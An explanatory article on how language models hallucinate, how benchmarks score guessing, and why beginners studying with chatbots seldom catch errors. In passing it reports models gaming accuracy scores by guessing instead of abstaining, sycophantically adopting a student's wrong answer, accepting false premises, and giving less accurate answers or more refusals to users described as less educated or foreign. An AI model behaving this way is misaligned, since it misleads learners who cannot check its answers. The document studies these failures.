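# Hallucination in language models used for learning: why beginners miss the errors

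## What a hallucination is and how often current models produce one

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many people use them to learn a new subject, asking for the meaning of a term, the gist of a paper or the steps of a calculation. Some of the answers are false, and these are commonly called hallucinations. A hallucination usually reads just like a true answer. Beginners have trouble noticing one because doing so usually takes the knowledge they are trying to gain.

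Sam Illingworth (2026) describes one such answer in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*. In April 2026 he asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to summarise a research paper, and the summary included the claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had written the paper with Kirsten Jack in 2018. They had run poetry workshops on environmental change with community groups in Manchester and Bristol, then read the participants' poems to learn what people knew and thought about the subject. They did not study memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper. The summary also gave the wrong year of publication. It had the tone of an abstract, and a precise percentage looks as if somebody has checked it. Illingworth caught the errors only because the paper was his, and he writes that he could not have detected them from the summary alone if the paper had been a stranger's.

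In *MonperrusBench*, Martin Monperrus (2026) similarly tested 29 models by collecting their statements about his own life and identifying the false ones. Unlike a learner, both men already knew the right answers.

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of writing and adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions fit that writing. In post-training, the developer adjusts the numbers further, using example answers and ratings of the model's own answers, to turn the text predictor into an assistant. The basic procedure does not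 check whether a finished sentence is true. A product can add a check, such as a web search, but without one the model produces right and wrong dates by the same computation and in equally confident wording.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. In a lecture at MIT, OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai defined it more briefly as false information that a language model outputs, according to *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026). The first definition also covers unsupported claims that happen to be true, such as a made-up page reference that turns out to be right. It excludes fiction that the user asked for and guesses that the model marks as guesses.

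*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common division between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Its intrinsic example is a question about how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, though the word has only one D. Another term, confabulation, is used when a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question but answers anyway. According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, such answers are arbitrary and can change when the question is repeated. A misconception that the model absorbed from its training text is more likely to recur in the same form, so asking twice is a poor test for it.

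Illingworth reports that he now almost never sees invented references in his own use. Instead he sees overclaims, where the source is real but the summary goes further than the source does, for example by turning a correlation into a cause. He cites a 2025 study that compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the texts, though some, including the Claude models, stayed close to them. On 100 medical articles that experts had also summarised, three of the models were almost five times as likely as the experts to generalise broadly. An overclaim is a hallucination under the definition above because the source does not support it, and it is harder to find than an invented reference because the source exists.

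Four other things resemble a hallucination. One is a reasoning slip, a wrong step in a calculation or an argument, such as a dropped minus sign. A reader can find the slip by redoing the step, but an invented date has no step to redo. The distinction isn't always clear. Kalai and colleagues classify a wrong count of the letters in a word as a hallucination, although they trace it to a weak method, since DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably by spelling the word out before it answers.

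An outdated fact, such as the name of a minister who has since left office, was true when somebody wrote the text that the model learned from. It misleads a learner as much as an invention would, but newer information can correct it. A disputed claim is one on which specialists disagree. A model that presents one side as settled misrepresents the state of the field, but no reference book can show that the claim itself is false. A lie is a statement that the speaker thinks is false and makes in order to deceive, while a hallucination requires no such intention. The closest human comparison, from Kalai and colleagues, is a student who does not know the answer to an exam question and writes something plausible.

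### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The researchers trace this behaviour to both stages of training.

Pretraining pushes a model towards false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. A model that has processed enough text will rarely misspell "Greetings", because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. If somebody's birthday is missing from the training text, nothing else in the text distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones, and all 365 possible sentences are equally good English.

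The formal version compares writing with sorting. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible falsehoods, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half of the items come from the true training text and half are random picks from E, and the task is to label each item valid or false. Any language model can serve as the labeller: call an item valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and false otherwise. Write err_iiv for the share of items that this rule mislabels (the letters stand for "Is it valid?"), and err for the probability that the model produces a falsehood when it writes freely. Then

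err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the gap between the probability that the model gives to all the items labelled valid and the share that those items have in real text. The proof is short:

- Take the falsehoods that the rule labels valid. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of E that they make up is no larger than the probability that the model writes one of them.
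- Take the true text that the rule labels false. Its share of all true text equals, to within δ, the probability that the model writes something from the low-probability region. What the model writes there is either a falsehood or one of at most |V| valid statements, each with a probability of 1/|E| or less.
- Add the two shares. The total is at most err + |V|/|E| + δ. Because each half of the test supplies half of the items, the total is also exactly twice err_iiv, which gives the formula.

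For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny. Ordinary pretraining also makes δ small, since a model with a large δ could fit its text better by rescaling its probabilities. With both terms small, a model must write falsehoods at about twice the rate at which it would mislabel them, and it mislabels a great many where no pattern exists.

Kalai and colleagues also derive a minimum hallucination rate from the training text alone. After pretraining, a model's hallucination rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Einstein's birthday appears many times, and models seldom get it wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of items appearing once in a sample can be used to estimate how much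 is missing from the sample.

The proof doesn't depend on the model writing one token at a time, which counts against the popular explanation that a model hallucinates because it starts a sentence it can't finish truthfully. The proof also doesn't show that a finished product must hallucinate. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and answered "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise explains that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can abstain by declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know.

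Post-training could teach models to abstain, but it does so only partly. Kalai and colleagues blame the way benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are scored. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a one in a hundred chance of being right then earns a hundredth of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that abstains when unsure. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by these scores. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors,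 but scored slightly lower on accuracy.

Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering. Multiplying this by (1 − t) gives p − t, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary exam marking, with no penalty for wrong answers.

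The right threshold depends on how much harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues remark that overstating a lift's capacity is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. That seems right if the student later discovers the mistake, but the harm is harder to measure if the student never does.

They tested the rule on four leading models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is the score for answering "I don't know" to every question. This is good evidence that the models were overconfident, but weaker evidence that marking caused this, because the experiment changed the instructions to finished models and did not train a model under the new rule.

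Later releases give the incentive account some indirect support, since they show that a model's tendency to guess can change a lot while its knowledge changes little. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, found that the model's rate of guessing on questions it could not answer correctly had fallen from 92% to 51%, while its accuracy had risen only modestly.

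### How often current models hallucinate

Those percentages come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed at Artificial Analysis to penalize guessing. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8; an answer of 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is wrong. Models work without web search or other tools. They are told to answer only if they are confident, and that no answer is better than a wrong one. A second model marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

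Three measures come out of this. With c for correct answers, p for partly correct ones, i for incorrect ones and a for abstentions:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score subtracts one point for each error, as the rule of Kalai and colleagues does at a threshold of 0.5. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the responses that were not correct. It shows how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, but because it excludes the questions the model got right, it does not on its own show how often the model is wrong.

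In November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the question set with version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy or had been published, added new ones and fixed ambiguous ones. Most models score lower on the new set. Even so, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a top net score of 54, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and a top accuracy of 68%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 39% on the easier questions a year earlier.

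On 17 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra second. It reported hallucination rates of 59% for Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra's predecessor had a rate of 51%, but the questions have changed since then, so the increase does not show that Astra is worse. A model with a 59% rate that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly would give wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40, so the rate does not mean that 59% of Astra's answers are false.

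Such counts can be worked out for particular models from the October scores. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 questions in 100 correctly and had a net score of 46. Since the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, about 22 answers were wrong, and the remaining 10 responses were abstentions or partly correct answers. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If it got c questions in 100 right, it got 0.11 × (100 − c) wrong, so c − 0.11 × (100 − c) = 54. This gives about 59 right and 5 wrong, with 37 abstentions or partial answers. The table adds two models from the 2025 launch, with counts worked out the same way from Jackson and colleagues' figures.

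| Model | Question set | Right, per 100 | Wrong, per 100 | Abstained or partly right, per 100 | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |

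(Rounding makes the last row add up to 101.)

Claude Fable 5.1 gives nine more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than four times as many false ones. The extra correct answers may be worth having for an expert who can reject the false ones. For someone who cannot tell them apart, Gemini 4 Carbon is less likely to mislead, since about one in fourteen of its answers is wrong, compared with about one in four for Fable 5.1, but it leaves more questions unanswered.

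The table also shows why the hallucination rate should be read alongside accuracy. Fable 5.1 makes fewer errors than Claude 4.1 Opus did but has a higher rate, because the rate is a share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and Fable 5.1 has far fewer of those. The lowest rate on the older question set in September 2026 was 1%, which Artificial Analysis recorded for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that declined every question would score 0% without helping anyone learn.

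### From expert questions to a beginner's questions

The error counts in the table do not predict how often models will make mistakes in an introductory course. Jackson and colleagues aimed for questions that only an expert in the field could answer, such as one about the heating value of coal coke, and they tested each question on models from many laboratories to make sure it was hard enough. The analysis of one-off facts also suggests that beginners' questions are easier for models. The facts a beginner needs first (the capital of a country, the definition of a derivative, the parts of a cell) appear thousands of times in the training text, and models rarely get such facts wrong. Kalai and colleagues give country capitals as an example of something models seldom hallucinate.

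This is a strong reason, and the best one, to think the problem is smaller for beginners than the benchmark suggests, but it has limits. Within a few minutes, beginners move beyond the core of a subject and ask about one-off facts, such as who first proved a theorem, what share of patients a treatment helps, or what a particular paper found. Illingworth, for example, asked for a plain summary of one article. Models can also get familiar material wrong, as GPT-5.1 did on physics concept tests.

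The AA-Omniscience benchmark measures how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. This behavior carries over to ordinary use, where models may well guess more often, because the benchmark tells them to abstain when in doubt and few learners think to type such an instruction. Reliability also varies by subject. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus was the most reliable model in law, software engineering and the humanities, while Grok 4 led in health and science, so a learner cannot assume that a model that is reliable in one subject will be as reliable in another.

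AA-Omniscience tests models without web search, but many chatbots can look a fact up before they answer. Kalai and colleagues count this lookup, called retrieval, among the effective remedies, because a fact that appeared once or never in the training text may be on a page that the model can open. How far the error rate falls depends on the quality of the search and on whether any page has the answer. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs knowledge of its own to search well, and Artificial Analysis gives the example of a programming question about "MCP", which stands for Model Context Protocol. A model that lacks this knowledge may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and retrieve the wrong material.

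Search also changes the kind of error models make. A model that has the source open is less likely to invent a reference, and Illingworth expects invented sources mainly from tools that cannot search. But it can still overstate what the source says, as most of the ten models did in the comparison of summaries, even though they had the original text. The learner now gets an answer with a link to a real page, and the error is a mismatch between what the answer claims and what the page says.

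A tutoring product differs from both the benchmark and the open chatbot because its makers can keep it to a fixed syllabus, supply it with the correct solutions to the exercises, and have a human tutor read its messages before a pupil does. Each measure reduces guessing, so a low error rate in a supervised product would be weak evidence that the same model is accurate for someone studying alone.

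## Why spotting an error takes knowledge that a learner lacks

Someone who studies alone with a chatbot has no tutor to take out the false answers and has to find them by reading. The argument that beginners do this badly runs as follows:

1. A wrong answer looks like a right one.
2. Without outside help, a reader notices an error only when the answer conflicts with something the reader already knows.
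3. A learner knows little about the subject.
4. Therefore a learner's detection rate, the share of wrong answers that they recognise as wrong, is low.

Outside help means anything other than the answer itself, such as a textbook or a teacher. The conclusion does not apply to a learner who uses outside help to check every answer, but doing so takes time and effort. Socrates raises the same problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asks the same question about modern specialists in *Experts* (2001).

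### Wrong answers that read well

A person's fluent answer is weak evidence that they know the subject. Goldman says that quick, smooth replies in a debate may show that a speaker has mastered the subject, but he warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound the same without that mastery. A language model writes smoothly about almost everything, so a reader can infer very little from the smoothness of any one answer.

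*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a small model that runs on the user's own device, found that the model's measured confidence was close to 100% whether its answers were right or wrong. This is an extreme case, since the model was the worst of the comparable small models on this measure. With larger models, someone who reads only the conclusion can miss doubts expressed earlier in the response. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They read 240 responses in which two such models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the intermediate steps contained expressions of doubt, but the model usually made small errors as it assembled its evidence, and its conclusion was coherent and confident.

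Learners do get some warning, because models sometimes hedge or abstain and some errors are clumsy enough to stand out. One ChatGPT user interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) could sometimes tell that an answer was wrong because it seemed "a weird way to say it". But clumsy errors may be getting rarer. Talkington and Molzahn (2025), in *VArsity*, describe a power-engineering course at Georgia Tech in which students had to find the errors in ChatGPT's solutions to exam problems. In autumn 2023, GPT-4's solution contained nearly a dozen significant errors, and 21 of 28 students found all or nearly all of them. In spring 2025, the solution from a newer model, o1, had three errors, and only 11 of 30 students found all three. The classes and the problems differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a better model makes fewer errors and that the remaining ones are harder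 to see.

### What a reader can compare an answer with

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that a layman who asks the right questions might expose a few quacks and incompetents, "but only the more obvious ones". A patient who suspects that a doctor is incompetent would generally have to know what doctors know to settle the matter. Most of the people interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* said that they could generally tell whether ChatGPT was right, especially on subjects they knew. These interviews are evidence of where users think they catch errors, but they can't show how many users miss, because people can't report errors they didn't notice.

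Hardwig thinks it is rational for a layman to believe an expert if the layman has good reason to think the expert has done the necessary inquiry. A layman has less reason to think this of a chatbot working without search, because a date in its answer doesn't show that anyone or anything looked it up.

Goldman is more hopeful than Hardwig. He divides what experts say into esoteric statements, which belong to the field and which a novice cannot judge from personal knowledge, and exoteric statements, which a novice may be able to judge. A statement can pass from one group to the other. The prediction of an eclipse is esoteric when an astronomer makes it, but on the day anyone can look up. Goldman then lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree:

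- the arguments that each gives, including how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each
- ratings by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A learner using a chatbot usually has only one source, so no disagreement prompts them to ask whether an answer is right. A second chatbot may answer differently, in which case at least one of the two answers is wrong or incomplete. Agreement is less informative. Goldman points out that a guru's followers add nothing to his credibility by repeating what he says, and two models that learned from much the same text may likewise repeat the same misconception. Track records are easier to use, since testers publish how often each model is right. But a learner might know from a track record that about one answer in ten is false and still have no way to tell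 which one.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can use Goldman's list to judge even human experts. For example, judging whether a hundred scientists agree independently or are following one another takes detailed knowledge of how their field works. Levy concludes that people use these signs well only when they start with sources that already deserve trust and extend that trust to new ones. A learner would therefore need outside help to start, from a good textbook or teacher.

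The weakest point of the argument is the step from knowing little about the subject to noticing few errors. A beginner in statistics can still do arithmetic, follow a simple inference and reread the exercise. If most errors conflicted with this kind of general knowledge, beginners would catch most of them.

### Which errors a beginner can catch

The table sorts six common kinds of error by what exposes them. The last column is a judgement and not a measurement.

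| Error | What exposes it | Can a beginner catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code that fails to run | An error message when the learner runs it | Yes, though code that runs and computes the wrong thing is much harder to catch |
| Self-contradiction | Two parts of the answer that disagree | Often, if both parts are in plain words, but the learner may not know which part is wrong |
| Invented reference | A search that finds no such work | Yes, with a search, but rarely by reading alone |
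| Wrong formula | Units that do not match, or a test case with a known answer | Sometimes |
| Subtly wrong definition | An example that the definition puts in the wrong class | Rarely, because the learner would need to know the example already |
| Flawed proof | A step that does not follow from the ones before it | Rarely, because a beginner finds many valid steps puzzling too |

*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined the feedback that GPT-4 gave to 70 students on a 38-task mock exam in an introductory statistics course in Munich. Although the model had the lecturers' correct solutions, 167 of its 2,389 pieces of feedback (7%) contained an error, broadly defined to include anything likely to confuse a first-year student.

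Some of these errors conflicted with things every student could see. In ten cases a student wrote that spending rises by 0.3021 euros for each extra euro of income, and the feedback rejected this on the grounds that the right answer was 30 cents. In 34 cases the feedback used numbers from an earlier table instead of the task's own table. In a question about owners of dogs and cats, it brought in birds and fish.

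Other errors could be spotted only with knowledge of statistics. Six pieces of feedback gave the impression that Spearman's correlation, a measure of how closely two variables move together, works only for continuous measurements such as height. It uses ranks, so it also suits ordinal data such as school grades, which have an order but no fixed distances between them. A student meeting the term for the first time would not know that the description was wrong. Another piece of feedback stated that the median can be estimated on a nominal or an ordinal scale "as long as the data can be ordered". Nominal data, such as eye colours, have no order, so the statement contradicts itself, but only a reader who knows what "nominal" means would notice.

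One of the regression errors falls between these two groups. The task was to predict a household's holiday spending from its income and from a variable that is 1 if the household has children and 0 if it has none. In 30 cases the feedback treated this variable as the number of children. For a household with an income of 2,700 euros and two children, it gave this calculation:

259.02195 + 0.27891 × 2700 − 66.71902 × 2 = 945.3599

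The left side actually comes to 878.64. The figure on the right is the correct prediction, which the sum gives with a 1 in place of the 2. A student with a calculator could find the mismatch without understanding regression, but might well keep the incorrect method and throw out the correct result.

Herklotz and colleagues divide the errors into those that students should notice quickly and those that "silently" introduce a wrong concept. They did not test this division on students, and they add that even the mistake about cents could mislead someone who was unsure of the answer. Feedback contained an error in about 2.6% of cases when the student's answer was correct and about 11% when it was incorrect, so the students who most needed an explanation were about four times as likely to get a faulty one.

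### Whether learners know where their knowledge ends

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Justin Kruger and David Dunning (1999) found that people with little skill are bad at judging how much they know. A beginner may therefore not realise which answers need checking. Kruger and Dunning tested students at Cornell University on humour, logic and grammar and asked them to estimate how they had done compared with others. Students in the bottom quarter scored, on average, at the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that recognising a right answer takes the same skill as producing one. In one experiment, the students with the best and worst grammar scores graded other people's tests. The weak students graded less accurately, and they did not lower their opinion of their own work after seeing better work.

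The gap between students' estimated and actual rank could appear even if weak students had as much insight into their ability as strong ones. Suppose all students guess that they are at the 62nd percentile. The bottom quarter, whose true average is 12.5, then overestimate themselves by about 50 points, and the top quarter, whose true average is 87.5, underestimate themselves by about 25, which is close to the published pattern. Luck in the test widens the gap, since the lowest scorers include some able people who estimated their rank reasonably but had a bad day. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, compared the self-rated and measured intelligence of 929 people with methods meant to avoid these problems. They found hardly any sign that less able people judged themselves less accurately.

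The objection weakens the claim that beginners are unusually overconfident, but the argument about hallucinations depends only on the simpler claim that people who know less recognise fewer errors. The grading experiment is more directly relevant to that claim than the percentile estimates are. Learners who know they are beginners can still be unable to tell which of ten answers is false.

### Errors that match the learner's own

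Sometimes a learner already holds a wrong belief, and a false answer may agree with it. This seems to have happened with the o1 solution in the Georgia Tech course. The task was to choose two electrical components, one of which could be switched on and off, to cancel a load's reactive power (power that flows back and forth without doing work). The reactive power varied from −36 to 60 units, and the components could cancel it perfectly at two points in this range. The o1 model put those points at the two ends, which seems natural but leaves up to 48 units uncancelled in the middle. Moving them inwards, to −12 and 36, cuts the worst case to 24.

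Seven of the 30 students found none of the three errors in this solution, although the exam had told them to look for errors and most of them were close to finishing a degree. One student solved the problem before looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer and did not know how to go on. Talkington and Molzahn suggest that newer models often make the same kinds of logical error as students. One class and one anecdote are weak evidence that this happens often, but they show that it can happen, and that solving a problem first, normally a good way to test a solution, will not reveal an error that the learner also makes. The next model, o3, solved the problem essentially correctly.

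A model can also pick up a mistake from the learner. *Check My Work?* (2025) simulated students who mentioned an answer when they asked a question. When that answer was wrong, the models' accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points, and when it was right, accuracy rose by almost as much. Accuracy changed most for GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model, and much less for the full-size models. This tendency to go along with the user, called sycophancy, makes errors more likely when the learner is least likely to object.

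### Questions that contain a mistake

Beginners also ask questions that rest on something false, such as why a treatment works when it does not. A good answer corrects the premise first. In its audit of the on-device model, *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* used 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about the properties of things that do not exist. The model made up an answer to 69% of them. A comparable Gemma model did so for about 26% and a Llama model for 13%, so the failure is not inevitable even in small models.

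Sathyanathan and colleagues ran a much larger test on models current in December 2025, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They turned about 13,000 claims into queries at five levels of insistence, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. With reasoning switched on, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. At the most insistent level, the range was 37% to 70%. These figures probably overstate the risk for an ordinary learner, because they count a neutral answer as a failure and most of the claims came from a game in which players wrote statements to fool one another. A student is also more likely to ask a hesitant question than to demand an article. Reasoning improved overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 points, and it made both right and wrong answers more decisive.

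Even when the model corrects the premise, the learner has to notice the correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, with requests from a student preparing for an exam or a professor looking for papers. Each request included a false statement and asked for reading or search terms on it. Across five languages, 65% of the replies objected to the statement in some way. Usually, fewer than half of these objected outright, and the rest used softer wording, such as calling the statement an oversimplification. The average reply was 47 lines long, and the objection took up two or three of them.

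The researchers then showed replies of this kind to 300 online workers who spoke English, German or Chinese, and asked them to rate the accuracy of the false statements before and after reading. English speakers rated the statement inaccurate 47% of the time after reading an outright correction, and 29% of the time after an indirect one. German speakers gave similar results, but the only replies that reliably changed Chinese speakers' minds began by agreeing with the statement and then objected indirectly. Paid workers may read less closely than students with an exam ahead of them. Still, the replies contained the right information, and English and German speakers failed to rate the statement inaccurate more than half the time.

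### Less accurate answers for some users

If models also gave worse answers to people with less education, the people least able to catch errors would get the most of them. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this by putting a short biography of an invented user before each multiple-choice question. In one comparison, the biographies differed in little besides education and country. Claude 3 Opus answered 95.6% of a set of school science questions correctly without a biography, 91.7% when the biography described an American with little schooling, and 69.3% when it described an Iranian with little schooling. GPT-4 showed no significant difference in the same comparison.

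Refusals account for part of Claude's drop, because the score counts them as incorrect. Claude refused almost 11% of questions when the biography described a foreign user with little education, and under 4% when there was no biography. Refusals are unfair to those users, but they are obvious, unlike false answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures and that few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way.

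Later tests give a mixed picture:

- *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) found that stating a user's identity changed how accurately Llama 3.3 70B answered, while the facts that could be read from the model's internal states stayed much the same. The model had the knowledge but did not always express it.
- Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared users who stated their race or nationality with users who wrote in a dialect. In two small models, stating an identity raised refusals, most clearly for Black users, and dialect brought them close to zero. They measured how closely answers resembled a Wikipedia text, which is only a rough guide to accuracy, and they did not vary education.
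- *ConsistencyAI* (2025) gave 25 models the same factual requests from different invented people. The answers were largely alike, with an average similarity of 0.86 on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers can of course be alike and all be wrong.
- *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found that a model which adapted its answers to a user's history taught facts less well than one that did not. A small language model played the learner, so the result may not carry over to people.

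It is therefore uncertain how much a user's education affects the accuracy of today's leading models. The evidence that language affects accuracy is stronger. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models make more errors in languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Burmese, and are much less accurate on questions in Amharic about Ethiopian culture than on questions about US culture.

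### A worked example

A reader can fail in two ways, by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one, which is a false alarm. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out signals from noise, treats the two together. Let w be the share of answers that are wrong, d the reader's detection rate and f the share of right answers that the reader rejects. Among the answers that the reader accepts, the share that is wrong is

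w(1 − d) / [w(1 − d) + (1 − w)(1 − f)]

Suppose that 10 of 100 answers are wrong. An expert detects 80% of the errors and a novice detects 15%, and both reject 5% of the correct answers. The 15% is about the rate that Li and colleagues measured in an experiment with learners. The other figures are illustrative.

| Reader | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Right answers rejected | Answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
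|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 8 | 2 | 4.5 | 87.5 | 2.3% |
| Novice | 1.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 94 | 9.0% |

The expert removes most of the errors. The novice reduces the share of wrong answers from 10% to 9%, while rejecting 5% of all answers at random would leave it at 10%. The novice is also usually mistaken when rejecting an answer, since 4.5 of the 6 rejected answers are right.

A novice who becomes more suspicious catches more errors but also rejects more right answers. In the theory, d′ (pronounced "d prime") measures a reader's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It equals z(d) − z(f), where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The expert's d′ is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5, and the novice's is −1.04 + 1.64, or about 0.6. To catch 80% of the errors with a d′ of 0.6, a novice would have to reject about 59% of the right answers, or 53 out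 of 90. About 5% of the 39 or so answers left would still be wrong, twice the expert's share.

### The objection that beginners ask easier questions

The example gives both readers the same 100 answers, but in practice beginners and experts ask about different things, and models make fewer mistakes on basic material. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) tested several models on the assignments from two courses. The models were close to perfect on Python programming at every level of difficulty. They were also close to perfect on easy questions in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, but the older models did worse on the medium and hard ones.

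This is the strongest objection to the argument, because it can mean that experts accept more errors than novices. Suppose, again for illustration, that a model errs on 2% of introductory questions and 20% of advanced ones. In 100 introductory questions, the novice sees 2 errors and accepts 1.7 on average. In 100 advanced questions, the expert sees 20 and accepts 4. The expert accepts more than twice as many errors, despite being far better at catching them. At these detection rates, the novice accepts more errors than the expert only if the model errs on more than 4.7% of introductory questions. GPT-4's feedback in the Munich statistics course had a higher error rate than that, at 7%, but GPT-4 is an old model and the count included minor slips of wording.

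The objection does not refute the argument's conclusion, which concerns the chance of catching an error once it appears. It does show that a learner with a low detection rate may still form few false beliefs by keeping to material on which the model is reliable. But learners do not always keep to such material, and a beginner's question can contain a false premise that a standard test question would not. If the novice in the example asks 100 of the advanced questions, they still catch at most 15% of the errors and miss at least 17.

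## How many errors learners catch

The novice's 15% detection rate in the worked example comes from *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics, planted false statements in its answers and counted how often learners reported them. Other studies have found detection rates from 26% to 92%. The studies differ in what the participants knew, what the researchers asked them to do and how many of the answers were wrong.

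### Statistics learners and planted errors

The chatbot was part of an online learning environment much like Coursera's. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot anything. They also had an online textbook and search engines, so they could check any answer they doubted. The researchers told participants to report any problem they noticed, using a button under each answer, and offered a small bonus for doing so.

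Each planted error was a specific factual mistake about the topic the learner was studying. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), published by lead researcher Tiffany Li's university, reports that learners had, on average, about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Participants who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a control group whose chatbot made no errors.

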